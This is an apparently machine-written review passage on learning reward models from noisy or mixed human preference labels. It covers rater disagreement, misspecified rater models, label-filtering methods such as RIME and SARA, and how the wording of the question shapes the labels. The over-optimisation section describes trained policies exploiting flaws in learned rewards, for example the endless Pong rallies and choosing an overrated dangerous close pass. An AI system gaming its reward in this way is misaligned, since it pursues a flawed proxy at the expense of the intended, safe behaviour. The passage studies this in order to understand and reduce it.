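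Fitting every individual vote does not solve the problem. The car that slows wins 30% of the votes, so its fitted reward settles 0.85 below that of the car that keeps its speed, and more labels only make that estimate more precise. The flip rate for this pair is effectively 70%, above the 50% at which the order reverses, but the rate across the whole dataset could still be 5% if such clips are rare.

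At least one of five raters spots the cyclist 83% of the time, so taking a closer look at every clip that any rater flags would catch most of these cases. But if each rater wrongly reports a hazard in 5% of safe clips, the five would also flag 23% of those clips. The 83% figure assumes that raters miss the cyclist independently. If the van hides her completely from the camera, all five miss her, and changing how their votes are counted won't help.

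### Raters with different aims

A group of raters can produce misleading labels even if each one answers carefully. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's answer but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the rater is, what she was asked to judge, or something she can see but the model isn't given. They proved that fitting a reward model in the usual way ranks behaviours by their *Borda count*, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others on average. The proof assumes unlimited labels, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any behaviour any score.

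For example, suppose 60% of raters care about progress and 40% about the safety of cyclists. The progress raters rank a close pass first, a wide pass second and waiting behind the cyclist third. The safety raters rank the wide pass first, waiting second and the close pass third. If the data contain only the two passes, the close pass wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher reward. If the data also contain waiting, the close pass still wins 60% on average, but the wide pass wins 40% against the close pass and 100% against waiting, an average of 70%, so it gets the higher reward. If the third clip is instead a crash that everyone ranks last, the close pass averages 80% and the wide pass 70%, so the close pass gets the higher reward again, even though every rater's preference between the two passes is the same in all three cases.

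With Borda counts, raters can also get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the progress raters in the example pretend to prefer waiting to the wide pass, the wide pass drops to 40%, waiting rises to 50%, and the close pass wins with 60%.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly raters prefer one behaviour to another. Suppose the progress raters value the close pass at 2 and the wide pass at 1, while the safety raters value the close pass at −10 and the wide pass at 1. The wide pass has the higher average value, 1 against −2.8. If the safety raters instead valued the close pass at 0, it would have the higher average, 1.2. The labels are identical in both cases, so no method could tell from them which pass has the higher average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved the general result that, even with unlimited comparisons, no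 algorithm that learns a single score for each behaviour can always recover the order of the average values.

Numerical scores can in principle recover the raters' average value for a behaviour, because a least-squares fit converges on the average score, provided that a 3 from one rater means the same as a 3 from another. With comparisons, the fit in effect replaces each rater's value for a behaviour with its place in her own ranking, so a crash counts as last place however much she dreads it. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that reducing the influence of extreme views can be good or bad. It can discount the views of a minority with a great deal at stake, but it can also stop a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome.

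The same paper shows that, despite hidden differences, the learned order of behaviours matches the order of their average values if the deviations from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every behaviour. This result also assumes a mild condition that normal and uniform noise both meet. General carelessness could meet these requirements, but disagreement concentrated on one kind of manoeuvre, such as the close passes in the example, does not.

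The evidence that this matters in practice comes from language models. In one dataset, raters judged half of the pairs by which reply was more helpful and half by which was less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to extract harmful answers. The model trained only on the harmlessness labels scored the harmful reply above the safe one 3.7% of the time, compared with 52.4% for the model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 25.1% for the model trained on both. A driving dataset would contain a similar mixture if some raters judged progress and others judged safety, and nobody recorded which.

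The researchers then trained reward models that give each reply a range of possible scores instead of a single number. In the version that learns a mean and a spread, the reply accounted for 89% of the variation in scores on the helpfulness data and 77% on the harmlessness data, but only 53% on the mixture. A designer could use this drop to detect that the labels combine different aims. When the researchers judged replies by the low end of the range, a second version scored the harmful reply higher only 13.4% of the time, and it was almost as accurate on ordinary prompts as the standard model trained on the mixture.

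### A wrong model of the rater

Random flips, missed hazards and mixed aims all make the Bradley–Terry formula an inaccurate model of the raters. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how much a slightly inaccurate model of a person can distort the inferred reward. They used demonstrations, in which a person performs the task herself, so their results apply to comparisons only by analogy. They measured the model's error by the *KL divergence*, which is zero when the assumed and actual probabilities of each action are identical and grows as they differ more.

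Hong and colleagues' first theorem shows that, for any task with continuous actions and any set of demonstrations, an arbitrarily small difference between a person's behaviour and the assumed model in every state can make the squared error in the inferred reward more than half of its largest possible value. The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. In the paper's example, the dataset contains a single action. The hypothetical person is a billion times more likely than the model assumes to choose an action in a tiny window around it, but only if the reward parameter is below 0.001. The window can be so narrow that her overall behaviour barely changes, yet the recorded action becomes strong evidence that the parameter is below 0.001. They consider such a person unlikely to exist.

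The paper's second theorem rules her out by requiring the logarithm of each action's probability to curve downwards, by at least some amount c, as the reward parameters change. Roughly, once raising a reward parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. The expected squared error in the reward parameters is then at most 2/c times the average KL divergence between the person's assumed and actual behaviour, so a more accurate model of people gives a tighter bound. The condition can fail in ordinary problems, including a simple navigation task in the paper.

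The limit can also be too loose to be useful. For people with false beliefs about how their actions affect the world, such as a driver who underestimates stopping distances, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most proportional to the error in those beliefs. But the multiplier includes 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the *discount factor*, the weight given to a reward one step in the future relative to the same reward now. At a common value of 0.99, that term alone is 10,000. The limit can also be loose for comparisons involving crashes. If a rater's choice between two clips counts as an action, the curvature of the Bradley–Terry model is P(1 − P), which is about 0.2 at a reward gap of 1 but only 0.001 at a gap of 6.9. The theorem would then allow roughly 200 times as much squared error at the larger gap for the same mistake about the rater.

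Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated randomness or cared too little about the future in three small grid worlds, and people with false beliefs or incomplete training in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game. Small differences between the assumed model and the person's behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The researchers also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, who often crashed because they did not properly account for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. As the researchers moved the assumed model from a near-perfect player towards this imitation, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate. But the unknown reward in these games was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad, whereas a driving reward has to balance many aims.

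*Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming a person is noisily rational reduced the performance of reward inference far more than the differences between types of irrationality did. It compared inference that always makes this assumption with inference that uses the correct type of irrationality, in randomly generated decision problems and in a simulated car. In one grid example, a person who looks at most four steps ahead heads for a nearby reward because the better one is farther away than that. An algorithm that assumes normal foresight concludes that the nearby reward must be almost as good.

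## How much labelling error can a trained controller tolerate?

A slightly wrong reward model can produce a badly behaved policy. The training algorithm selects for behaviour with a high learned reward, so it favours behaviour whose reward the model overestimates.

### Why training magnifies reward errors

Suppose a car can choose among 100 equally good manoeuvres, and the reward model scores each with an independent error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1. On average, the model overrates the highest-scoring manoeuvre by about 2.5. With 10,000 manoeuvres, the figure rises to about 3.9, so a more thorough search finds larger errors.

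If the manoeuvres also differ in true quality, again with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 100 appears 3.5 better than average, but only half of that advantage is real. The car gains about 1.8, compared with 2.5 under a perfect reward model. Rare, large errors do far more damage. Suppose the model scores 99 manoeuvres correctly, all between 0 and 1, but gives a score of 2 to a dangerously close pass whose true reward is −10. The average error is only 0.12, yet the policy chooses the close pass every time.

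*RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves a limit on how far reward errors can build up over time. If the learned reward is off by δ per step on average, the estimate of a policy's total future reward is off by at most δ + γδ + γ²δ + … = δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, the limit is 100 times δ. But δ is an average over the situations and actions that this policy produces. Once training changes the policy, the car meets other situations, where the reward model may be much less accurate.

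This problem, known as over-optimisation, can occur even when every label is correct. The reward model behind the endless Pong rallies was trained on error-free labels, all from early play. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) found that policies persistently exploited flaws in the learned reward only when the researchers stopped collecting labels during training. New labels help because raters can mark down the exploit once it appears. In driving, this works only if raters can see the hazard in the video.

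### Human labels against error-free ones

In an early study, Christiano and colleagues compared labels from people with labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. On their simulated robot tasks, a human label was typically 50% to 100% as useful as an error-free one. Human labels did clearly better than the program's on one task, Ant, which involves a four-legged robot. The researchers had told raters to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright, and this guided learning better than a similar bonus in the reward formula.

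Raters' habit of rewarding progress helped in the driving game Enduro for a similar reason. An untrained policy that presses buttons at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so neither the game's score nor error-free labels based on it give the policy much to learn from. A different training algorithm, DQN, did about as well from the score alone as the original algorithm did from human labels, so the labels mainly made up for weak exploration. In the puzzle game Qbert, by contrast, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, perhaps because the short clips confused raters.

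These comparisons are rough. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the program's results are averages of three or five runs. One of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks, and a contractor's irregular working hours made progress uneven on a third task. The experiments also don't show how many human labels were wrong. But *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* again found that a program's labels were more effective than people's.

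### Simulated teachers

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) replaced human raters with simulated teachers to isolate the effect of each kind of error. These teachers are programs that have access to the true reward and deviate from it in one chosen way.

| Teacher | How it answers | A rater of driving who does the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Follows the Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it often gets near-ties wrong | Wavers between two similar stops |
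| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of correct answers, however large the gap | Presses the wrong key |
| Skipping | Gives no answer when both clips earn little reward | Passes over two botched lane changes |
| Indifferent | Calls two clips equal when their returns are close | Marks two ordinary stops as a tie |
| Short-sighted | Counts each step 10% less than the step after it | Remembers the smooth stop but not the close pass before it |

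For the skipping teacher, "little" means less than a tenth of what the current policy usually earns in a clip of that length. For the indifferent teacher, "close" means that two clips differ by less than that amount. The short-sighted teacher judges a clip mostly by its end, so in a clip of 50 steps, the last ten carry about 65% of the weight.

Lee and colleagues tested two training algorithms: an updated version of the 2017 method, and PEBBLE, which lets the robot explore before it receives any labels. They used two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks, with ten runs each. Both algorithms did fairly well with the skipping and indifferent teachers but often did poorly with the random and mistaken ones. On the four-legged walking task, the skipping and indifferent teachers gave better results than a perfect teacher who had to choose every time. Training on softened labels (0.95 and 0.05 instead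 of 1 and 0) barely reduced the damage from mistakes.

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which pairs to label. On the four-legged task, the policy learned more from pairs for which the reward model's prediction was uncertain, even though the indifferent teacher called more of those pairs equal. With human raters, choosing such pairs could add labelling errors, because people answer close pairs less consistently. The mistaken teacher can't reproduce that effect, since it errs equally often on easy and hard pairs.

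Two later papers describe the B-Pref results more strongly than Lee and colleagues did. Cheng and colleagues write that B-Pref shows 10% wrong labels can "dramatically degrade" performance, and Rajaram and colleagues write that the damage can be significant. Lee and colleagues wrote only that the algorithms "often" did poorly with wrong labels, and reported the results as graphs. Both later papers include tables that allow a closer check.

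### Filtering suspect labels

Cheng and colleagues designed their method, RIME, to find and remove wrong labels while the robot is still learning. It builds on PEBBLE, in which the robot starts by earning a temporary reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. PEBBLE then switches to a reward model with arbitrary starting values, and the policy can lose much of what it learned while exploring. RIME gives the reward model a *warm start* by training it to predict the temporary reward during exploration, so it is already partly trained when the first labels arrive.

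After each batch of questions, RIME compares all the labels collected so far with the reward model's predictions. It gives each label a surprise score of −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigned to the rater's answer. An answer with a probability of 50% scores 0.69, and one with 5% scores 3.0.

RIME then trains only on labels whose score is below a threshold. Suppose the model gives every correct label a probability of at least 80%. A reversed label then has a probability of at most 20%, so its score is at least 1.6, and a threshold just below 1.6 separates correct labels from reversed ones perfectly. In practice the correct labels aren't known in advance, so RIME calculates the threshold from the highest score among the labels it used in the previous round, and adds a margin for unfamiliar behaviour that generally shrinks as training goes on. A label above the threshold stays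 in the database, and RIME may use it again later. If the model gives the rater's answer a probability below 1 in 1,000, RIME reverses the label before training on it.

The table compares PEBBLE and RIME with a fixed number of labels per task. Results are means and standard deviations over five runs, given as scores based on the true reward for the walking tasks (Walker and Quadruped) and as success rates in per cent for the robot-arm tasks (Button Press and Hammer).

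| Task and labels | Method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 877 ± 44 | 749 ± 123 | 490 ± 252 | 230 ± 172 |
| | RIME | 959 ± 3 | 909 ± 132 | 806 ± 162 | 493 ± 91 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 620 ± 194 | 292 ± 166 | 171 ± 26 | 125 ± 38 |
| | RIME | 678 ± 33 | 484 ± 166 | 400 ± 166 | 117 ± 24 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 100 ± 0 | 93 ± 11 | 22 ± 15 | 18 ± 25 |
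| | RIME | 100 ± 0 | 99.9 ± 0.3 | 92 ± 16 | 39 ± 34 |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37 ± 45 | 37 ± 41 | 20 ± 18 | 16 ± 12 |
| | RIME | 56 ± 27 | 47 ± 44 | 41 ± 48 | 2 ± 3 |

Flipping 10% of the labels cut PEBBLE's score by about half on Quadruped and by 15% on Walker, but had little effect on the robot-arm tasks. At 20%, PEBBLE lost most of its performance on Quadruped and Button Press. These comparisons assume that the results without flips, which come from a separate experiment, used the same numbers of labels, as they appear to have done.

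RIME did much better than PEBBLE at a flip rate of 20%, but at 30% it was no better on Quadruped and worse on Hammer. This is easy to miss because the paper's main comparisons use at least twice as many labels at flip rates of 20% and above. Doubling the labels at 30% raised RIME's score on Walker from 493 to 741 and its success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80%. On Hammer, RIME reached about 59% success with 80,000 labels, which would take a person almost 90 hours at four seconds per comparison.

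Extra labels helped less at higher flip rates. With 45% of labels reversed, RIME's score on Walker rose from 164 with 1,000 labels to 313 with 10,000. At 50%, where the labels are random, it still scored 217 with 10,000 labels. The labels may therefore have contributed little to PEBBLE's score of 230 at a flip rate of 30%.

Much of RIME's advantage comes from leaving out surprising labels, and a simpler filtering rule achieves part of it. Cheng and colleagues tried dropping a growing share of the worst-fitting labels, up to 30%, when the true flip rate was also 30%. This rule almost matched RIME on Quadruped and came close on Button Press, but fell well short on Walker and Hammer. It also benefited from a limit equal to the true flip rate, which nobody would know for human raters.

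Cheng and colleagues also tested RIME with five students who had no background in robotics. The students compared clips of a one-legged robot, knowing only that it should learn to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a reward formula written by experts, yet RIME learned to do consecutive backflips from 100 labels and clearly outperformed PEBBLE. In the simulated tests, RIME failed on a running task when 40% of the labels were randomly flipped, even with ten times the usual number of labels. The tasks aren't directly comparable, but the students' answers were probably more informative than the randomly flipped labels. Many of the contradictions may have involved near-ties, or the formula may have been a poor description of a good backflip.

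### Scoring behaviour by similarity

Rajaram and colleagues' method, SARA, avoids relying on any single comparison. It puts the preferred clips from all pairs in one set, the rejected clips in another, and tied clips in both. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers. SARA then splits each set randomly into two halves, and a second network summarises each half as another list. Training makes summaries from the same set more similar and summaries from different sets less similar. The halves change in every round, so the networks have to find features that many preferred clips share.

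SARA then freezes the networks and summarises the whole preferred set once. The reward at each moment is the *cosine similarity* between this summary and a description of the behaviour so far, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A reversed label in a Bradley–Terry model pushes the reward gap the wrong way, most strongly when the model was confident in the correct order. The same error in SARA puts one bad clip in the preferred set, where it has little influence if it looks unlike the rest.

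The method also loses information by splitting the pairs. A crash counts as preferred behaviour if a rater chose it as the milder of two, and one of two excellent stops counts as rejected.

Rajaram and colleagues randomly flipped some existing human labels, using 100 to 500 labelled pairs per task. The column for no added flips therefore still includes any mistakes the raters made. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, flipping 20% of all labels at random would bring the expected total to 26%. The table compares SARA with Preference Transformer (PT), a Bradley–Terry reward model, and with training on the true reward. Scores are means and standard deviations over eight runs.

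| Task | True reward | Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 92 ± 14 | PT | 74 ± 21 | 86 ± 8 | 50 ± 26 | 59 ± 18 |
| | | SARA | 85 ± 3 | 84 ± 4 | 83 ± 6 | 66 ± 29 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 81 ± 45 | PT | 90 ± 28 | 79 ± 30 | 68 ± 36 | 53 ± 25 |
| | | SARA | 80 ± 48 | 85 ± 32 | 85 ± 17 | 83 ± 26 |
| Walker2d, medium-replay | 78 ± 16 | PT | 74 ± 8 | 75 ± 7 | 72 ± 11 | 62 ± 19 |
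| | | SARA | 78 ± 6 | 78 ± 8 | 76 ± 13 | 68 ± 19 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 108 ± 9 | PT | 110 ± 1 | 110 ± 1 | 109 ± 2 | 94 ± 17 |
| | | SARA | 108 ± 5 | 109 ± 4 | 108 ± 6 | 109 ± 4 |
| Kitchen, partial | 45 ± 31 | PT | 59 ± 16 | 59 ± 18 | 59 ± 19 | 51 ± 22 |
| | | SARA | 65 ± 13 | 63 ± 14 | 64 ± 15 | 55 ± 24 |
| Kitchen, mixed | 54 ± 16 | PT | 53 ± 10 | 53 ± 10 | 45 ± 17 | 50 ± 20 |
| | | SARA | 51 ± 6 | 50 ± 8 | 49 ± 14 | 43 ± 16 |

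Across all tasks and flip rates, SARA beat PT in 16 of 24 comparisons, by 5.5 points on average. Each method won half of the comparisons with no added flips or with 10%, so SARA's lead comes from the higher flip rates, where it won 10 of 12. On average, SARA also beat PT with the rule that drops the worst-fitting labels, and DPPO, which trains a policy without a reward model. DPPO's score on one Hopper task fell from 108 to 29 when 20% of the labels were flipped but was 55 at 40%, so some of these swings are probably chance.

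### Is 10% a threshold?

Rajaram and colleagues cite Sun and colleagues (2025) for the claim that Bradley–Terry models do worse than an alternative once more than 10% of labels are wrong. That result comes from language models, and the robot results match it only loosely. PT averaged 77 over the six tasks both with no added label flips and with 10% flipped, then fell to 67 at 20% and 61 at 40%. But Rajaram and colleagues also built a Bradley–Terry version of SARA that learns from individual clips, and tested it on four of the tasks. It was worse than SARA throughout but hardly deteriorated, averaging 80 at 10% and 78 at 40%. PEBBLE, also a Bradley–Terry method, lost half its score on Quadruped at 10%.

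These results show no common threshold. Part of the difference probably comes from how freely the policy can search. PEBBLE and RIME train online, so the robot keeps trying new behaviour and can find actions that the reward model overrates. Rajaram and colleagues trained policies on fixed recordings, using an algorithm that avoids actions absent from them. If the recordings are good, the policy can do well even with a poor reward. In their tests on the Kitchen task with partial recordings, both methods scored higher with 40% of labels flipped than the policy trained on the true reward.

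The learned rewards got worse at lower error rates than the policies' scores did. On Walker2d with expert recordings, the correlation between PT's reward and the true reward at each step fell from 0.50 without added flips to 0.33 at 10% and 0.11 at 20%, while the policy's score stayed at about 110. SARA's correlation stayed above 0.8 over the same range. A low correlation at single steps doesn't prove that a reward model ranks whole clips badly, because the model may credit a good outcome to a different moment. But a designer who looked only at the policy's score would have missed the change, and the same reward model could cause problems if a later policy were free to explore.

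### Correct warnings that look like mistakes

Enduro is the only one of these tasks that involves driving, and the added errors fall on labels at random. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated errors differ from people's and call for more realistic ones. Errors that raters share would be harder to catch. If the camera angle hides the danger of close passes, raters would make the same mistake and the model would soon learn to predict it. RIME would then keep the wrong labels, and SARA would treat them as part of the common pattern.

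Filtering can also delete correct labels. Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are accidental errors and another 10 are correct warnings about a half-hidden cyclist, a situation the reward model hasn't learned to recognise. All 110 contradict the model's predictions. If a filter removes them, about 91% of the deleted labels are errors, but all 10 warnings are lost too.

RIME's threshold can become strict enough for this to happen. In tests with 30% of labels flipped, the threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, so RIME left out labels to which the model gave a probability below about 38% on Walker and 49% on Button Press. On Button Press, it therefore ignored almost every label that contradicted the model. If the model were more than 99.9% confident that keeping speed was better, RIME would reverse the warning and train the car to keep its speed. Removing the reversal step lowered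 RIME's average score in most of the tests, but those tests contained no rare hazards whose labels the step could have wrongly reversed.

SARA could undervalue a rare manoeuvre even if every label were correct. Its reward measures similarity to the preferred set as a whole, so an emergency stop could score poorly if most preferred clips show steady driving. Rajaram and colleagues also tried subtracting the similarity to rejected clips, but found that the method worked well without this step. A car that drives normally until just before a collision might therefore earn a high reward for most of the drive.

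An average score can make rare failures easy to overlook, and it doesn't show how much training runs differ. With 10% of labels flipped, RIME's success rate on Button Press was 99.9%, which is excellent for a robot arm. A car with the same success rate at pedestrian crossings, passing ten of them a day, would fail about once every 100 days. At the same flip rate, RIME's success rate on Hammer was 47% with a standard deviation of 44 points, so some training runs must have produced far better policies than others from labels of the same quality.

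## Does the wording of the question change what is learned?

A preference label records which clip a rater chose but not what she was judging. The algorithm has to assume what she was judging, and a wrong assumption can turn a careful answer into a wrong reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two clips of a car moving fast near a brick wall. In the first, the car heads for the wall, but the clip ends before it hits. In the second, the car is about to crash but escapes with a scrape. A rater who counts only what happened should choose the first clip, because a scrape is worse than no contact, while a rater who considers how well the car was driven should choose the second.

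### Judging outcomes or decisions

The standard method assumes that raters compare outcomes, so it puts each clip's partial return, R, into the Bradley–Terry formula.

Knox and colleagues proposed regret instead, which requires two more quantities. V\*(s) is the total future reward that the best possible policy would collect, on average, from state s. Q\*(s, a) is the same total if the car first takes action a and drives perfectly afterwards. The regret of a clip adds up what each action gave away:

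regret = [V\*(s₁) − Q\*(s₁, a₁)] + … + [V\*(sₙ) − Q\*(sₙ, aₙ)]

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

A perfectly driven clip has a regret of 0. If each action has only one possible outcome, regret simplifies to V\*(start) − (R + V\*(end)). A third model, *change in expected return*, scores a clip by R + V\*(end) − V\*(start). This score equals negative regret when outcomes are certain, but it also includes the effect of luck when they are not.

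Suppose a delivery van on a grid is 6 moves from its goal. Each move costs 1, reaching the goal gives 50, and each coin gives 1 the first time the van collects it. The best plan is to drive straight to the goal, which earns 50 − 6 = 44. In clip A the van makes three moves away from the goal and collects coins on the last two. In clip B it makes three moves towards the goal.

| Clip | Partial return | Best total from where it ends | Regret |
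|---|---|---|---|
| A: away, two coins | −3 + 2 = −1 | 50 − 9 = 41 | 44 − (−1 + 41) = 4 |
| B: towards the goal | −3 | 50 − 3 = 47 | 44 − (−3 + 47) = 0 |

The partial-return model predicts that raters will choose A 88% of the time, because A's partial return is 2 higher than B's. The regret model predicts that they will choose B 98% of the time, because B's regret is 4 lower than A's.

Suppose raters judge decisions and choose B 98% of the time, but the algorithm assumes partial return. Both clips contain three moves and neither reaches the goal, so if the reward depends only on moves, coins and the goal, only the coins can explain the preference. To produce a gap of 4 in partial return, each coin must be worth −2, and the van will learn to avoid coins. The opposite mistake is just as bad. If raters judge outcomes and choose A 88% of the time, but the algorithm assumes regret, it can explain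 their answers by valuing a coin at 4. The van will then take a six-move detour to collect two coins.

Reading regret-based answers as partial return does less harm if the reward model can score every position and move separately. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this mistake. The algorithm learns the *optimal advantage*, the negative of a single action's regret, instead of the reward. The best move in each position then scores 0 and every other move scores less, so a policy that follows these scores can still drive well. But the scores depend on where the goal is, so they would be wrong if it moved.

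### What outcomes leave out

Knox and colleagues also examined what an algorithm could learn from unlimited labels if raters followed each model exactly. In one of their examples, a car can take a safe option worth 0 or a gamble with equal chances of a win and a loss of 10. The gamble is worthwhile if the win is worth 11 but not if it is worth 9. In both cases, raters who judge outcomes without error prefer a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, so their labels cannot be used to tell whether the car should gamble. Raters who judge decisions prefer the gamble if the win is worth 11, even in clips where the car lost, and prefer the safe option if the win is worth 9.

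Partial return also leaves the reward ambiguous in tasks that can end early. Adding 2 to the reward for every move changes it from -1 to +1. This adds 6 to both clips in a three-move comparison, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But the van now collects more reward the longer it drives, so the best policy is never to reach the goal. Comparisons in which one clip ends sooner can rule this out, because the change adds less to the clip with fewer moves.

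If raters compare clips by regret, unlimited labels on every possible pair of clips always identify the best policies. Clips with zero regret beat all the others, and together they contain every best action in every position. The proof assumes that raters recognise good decisions, which Knox and colleagues acknowledge is less likely when raters have little expertise. The model also assumes that the rater expects perfect driving after the clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a related model, *bootstrapped return*, that accounts for the rater's actual beliefs about the future.

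### Which model fits people better

To find out which model describes real choices, Knox and colleagues recruited people online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

The average cross-entropy loss was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for partial return, where lower is better and guessing gives 0.69. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the answer a person chose, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for a guess. Regret predicted people's answers better, but it left most of the variation in them unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the van whose position improved more, an improvement that partial return does not count.

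The regret model also learned better policies from small sets of these preferences. With larger sets, both models produced near-optimal policies, but the partial return model needed a second batch of comparisons that the researchers had collected solely to improve its results. Without that batch, it did worse than moving at random.

Knox and colleagues suspected that people can judge either outcomes or decisions, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this idea in five experiments, most of them with the same delivery game. Each move subtracts 1 from the score on white road and 2 on brick road. A coin adds 1 and a roadblock subtracts 1. Reaching the destination adds 50 and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either one ends the game. The researchers taught raters these values beforehand but did not give them to the learning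 algorithm, so they could check whether people's answers followed a given rule and how well the learned policy scored.

### Displaying the score and training the raters

In the first experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked all raters "Which shows better behavior?" They showed 39 people each clip's partial return and 43 people its regret, labelled "opportunity cost". A control group of 42 saw only the clips. Nobody told the raters to use the numbers, but their answers followed the displayed statistic much more closely than the control group's did.

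Part of that difference may come from the choice of clips. In 46% of the pairs shown to the partial-return group, one clip ended early, compared with 21% in the control group. Most people probably find those pairs easy, since reaching the destination is worth 50. But even if both groups had followed the partial-return rule on every such pair, their answers would have matched it on about 54% of the remaining pairs with the display and 35% without.

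Raters don't always follow a displayed score. In a robot-control study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers saw each clip's total reward above the animation, as a reference for close pairs. In one kind of comparison, most of them preferred the clip with the lower total, because behaviour that scores well can still look clumsy.

In practice, researchers cannot show raters the true partial return or regret, because the reward is what the algorithm has to learn. In their second experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore trained raters to apply a rule themselves, with ten people in each group. Trainees learned to calculate the statistic, studied a worked example, and practised on pairs of clips with feedback. They then compared 50 pairs without seeing any numbers. Their question also stated the rule, as in "which path has the highest score so far?", while the control group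 answered "Which path do you prefer?" The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the training and the question.

Each trained group followed its rule significantly more often than the control group. Training raters to judge by regret led to near-optimal policies more often, but training them to judge by partial return led to worse policies, probably because of the problem with tasks that end early. This experiment used mostly random moves, so few pairs contained a clip in which the van reached the destination. When the researchers added 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels, the partial-return policies improved.

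They then trained new groups on the delivery game and had them compare clips from a spaceship game with different rewards. Partial-return training carried over to the new game, but regret training didn't. The regret group found it harder to focus (2.4 against 1.2 on a seven-point scale), which suggests the extra calculation tired them. Even so, the policies learned from their answers were near-optimal more often than those learned from the control group's. The training had not brought their answers closer to the regret rule, so something else, possibly chance, must have improved the policies.

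### Changing only the question

The third method needs no training, so it would be the easiest to use in a driving study. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave three groups of nine people the same instructions about the game and the same set of clips, and varied only the question:

- "Which path do you prefer?" for the control group.
- "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage judgements by partial return.
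- "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage judgements by regret.

The researchers had chosen the last two by ranking several candidates and voting among themselves. Only the question about immediate outcomes significantly shifted answers towards the intended model (p below 0.05). The effect was modest. Answers matched the partial-return rule 65% of the time, compared with 55% in the control group. The question about decision-making had no clear effect (p = 0.685), and the share of answers matching the regret rule was slightly lower than in the control group.

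A follow-up with ten people per group added tunnels that moved the van to a random place on the map. Entering a tunnel was a good decision far from the destination and a bad one close to it, regardless of where the van landed. The control question and the decision-making question stayed the same. A third group answered "Which path do you prefer to start with?", which the researchers chose to encourage judgements by change in expected return. Neither the decision-making question nor the "start with" question significantly shifted answers towards its intended model, but the "start with" question significantly shifted them towards regret.

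For each experiment, the table shows the share of answers that matched the rule and how often the learned policies were near-optimal compared with the control group's. Near-optimal means scoring at least 90% of the way from the average score of random driving to the best possible score.

| Method | People per group | Rule | Control group | Influenced group | Learned policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
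| Display the statistic | 39 and 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% | Better |
| | 43 and 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% | Better |
| Train raters | 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% | Worse |
| | 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% | Better |
| Train, then change game | 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% | Better |
| | 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% | Better |
| Change the question | 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% | Better |
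| | 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% | Better |
| Change the question, random outcomes | 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% | Better |
| | 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% | Mixed |

In all four experiments that compared the two rules, the control group's answers matched regret more often than partial return. This agrees with Knox and colleagues' earlier result, although much the same team ran both studies. These results suggest that an algorithm assuming partial return will often misinterpret answers to a neutral question. The designer can change either the raters' answers or the algorithm's assumption. The regret rule needed less intervention from the start, but it makes learning harder because the algorithm has to estimate the best possible future reward each time it updates the reward model.

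The evidence that changing the question is enough by itself to change people's answers is weak. The significance tests treated every answer as independent, but each group's 450 answers came from only nine people. If two answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.1, those 450 answers would be about as informative as 76 independent ones. The ten-point rise for the immediate-outcomes question would then be only about 1.3 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The researchers also removed 33 of the 60 participants for poor understanding or inattention, so the results describe people who understood the game unusually well.

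The policy results are even less certain, because the researchers only compared curves, without a statistical test. In the nine-person experiment, both new questions led to near-optimal policies more often than the control question did, even though the decision-making question had no measurable effect on how well answers fitted its rule. In a driving study, raters would also have to notice the hazards themselves and decide how much each one matters, whereas the grid had known prices.

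### When the algorithm takes the instruction into account

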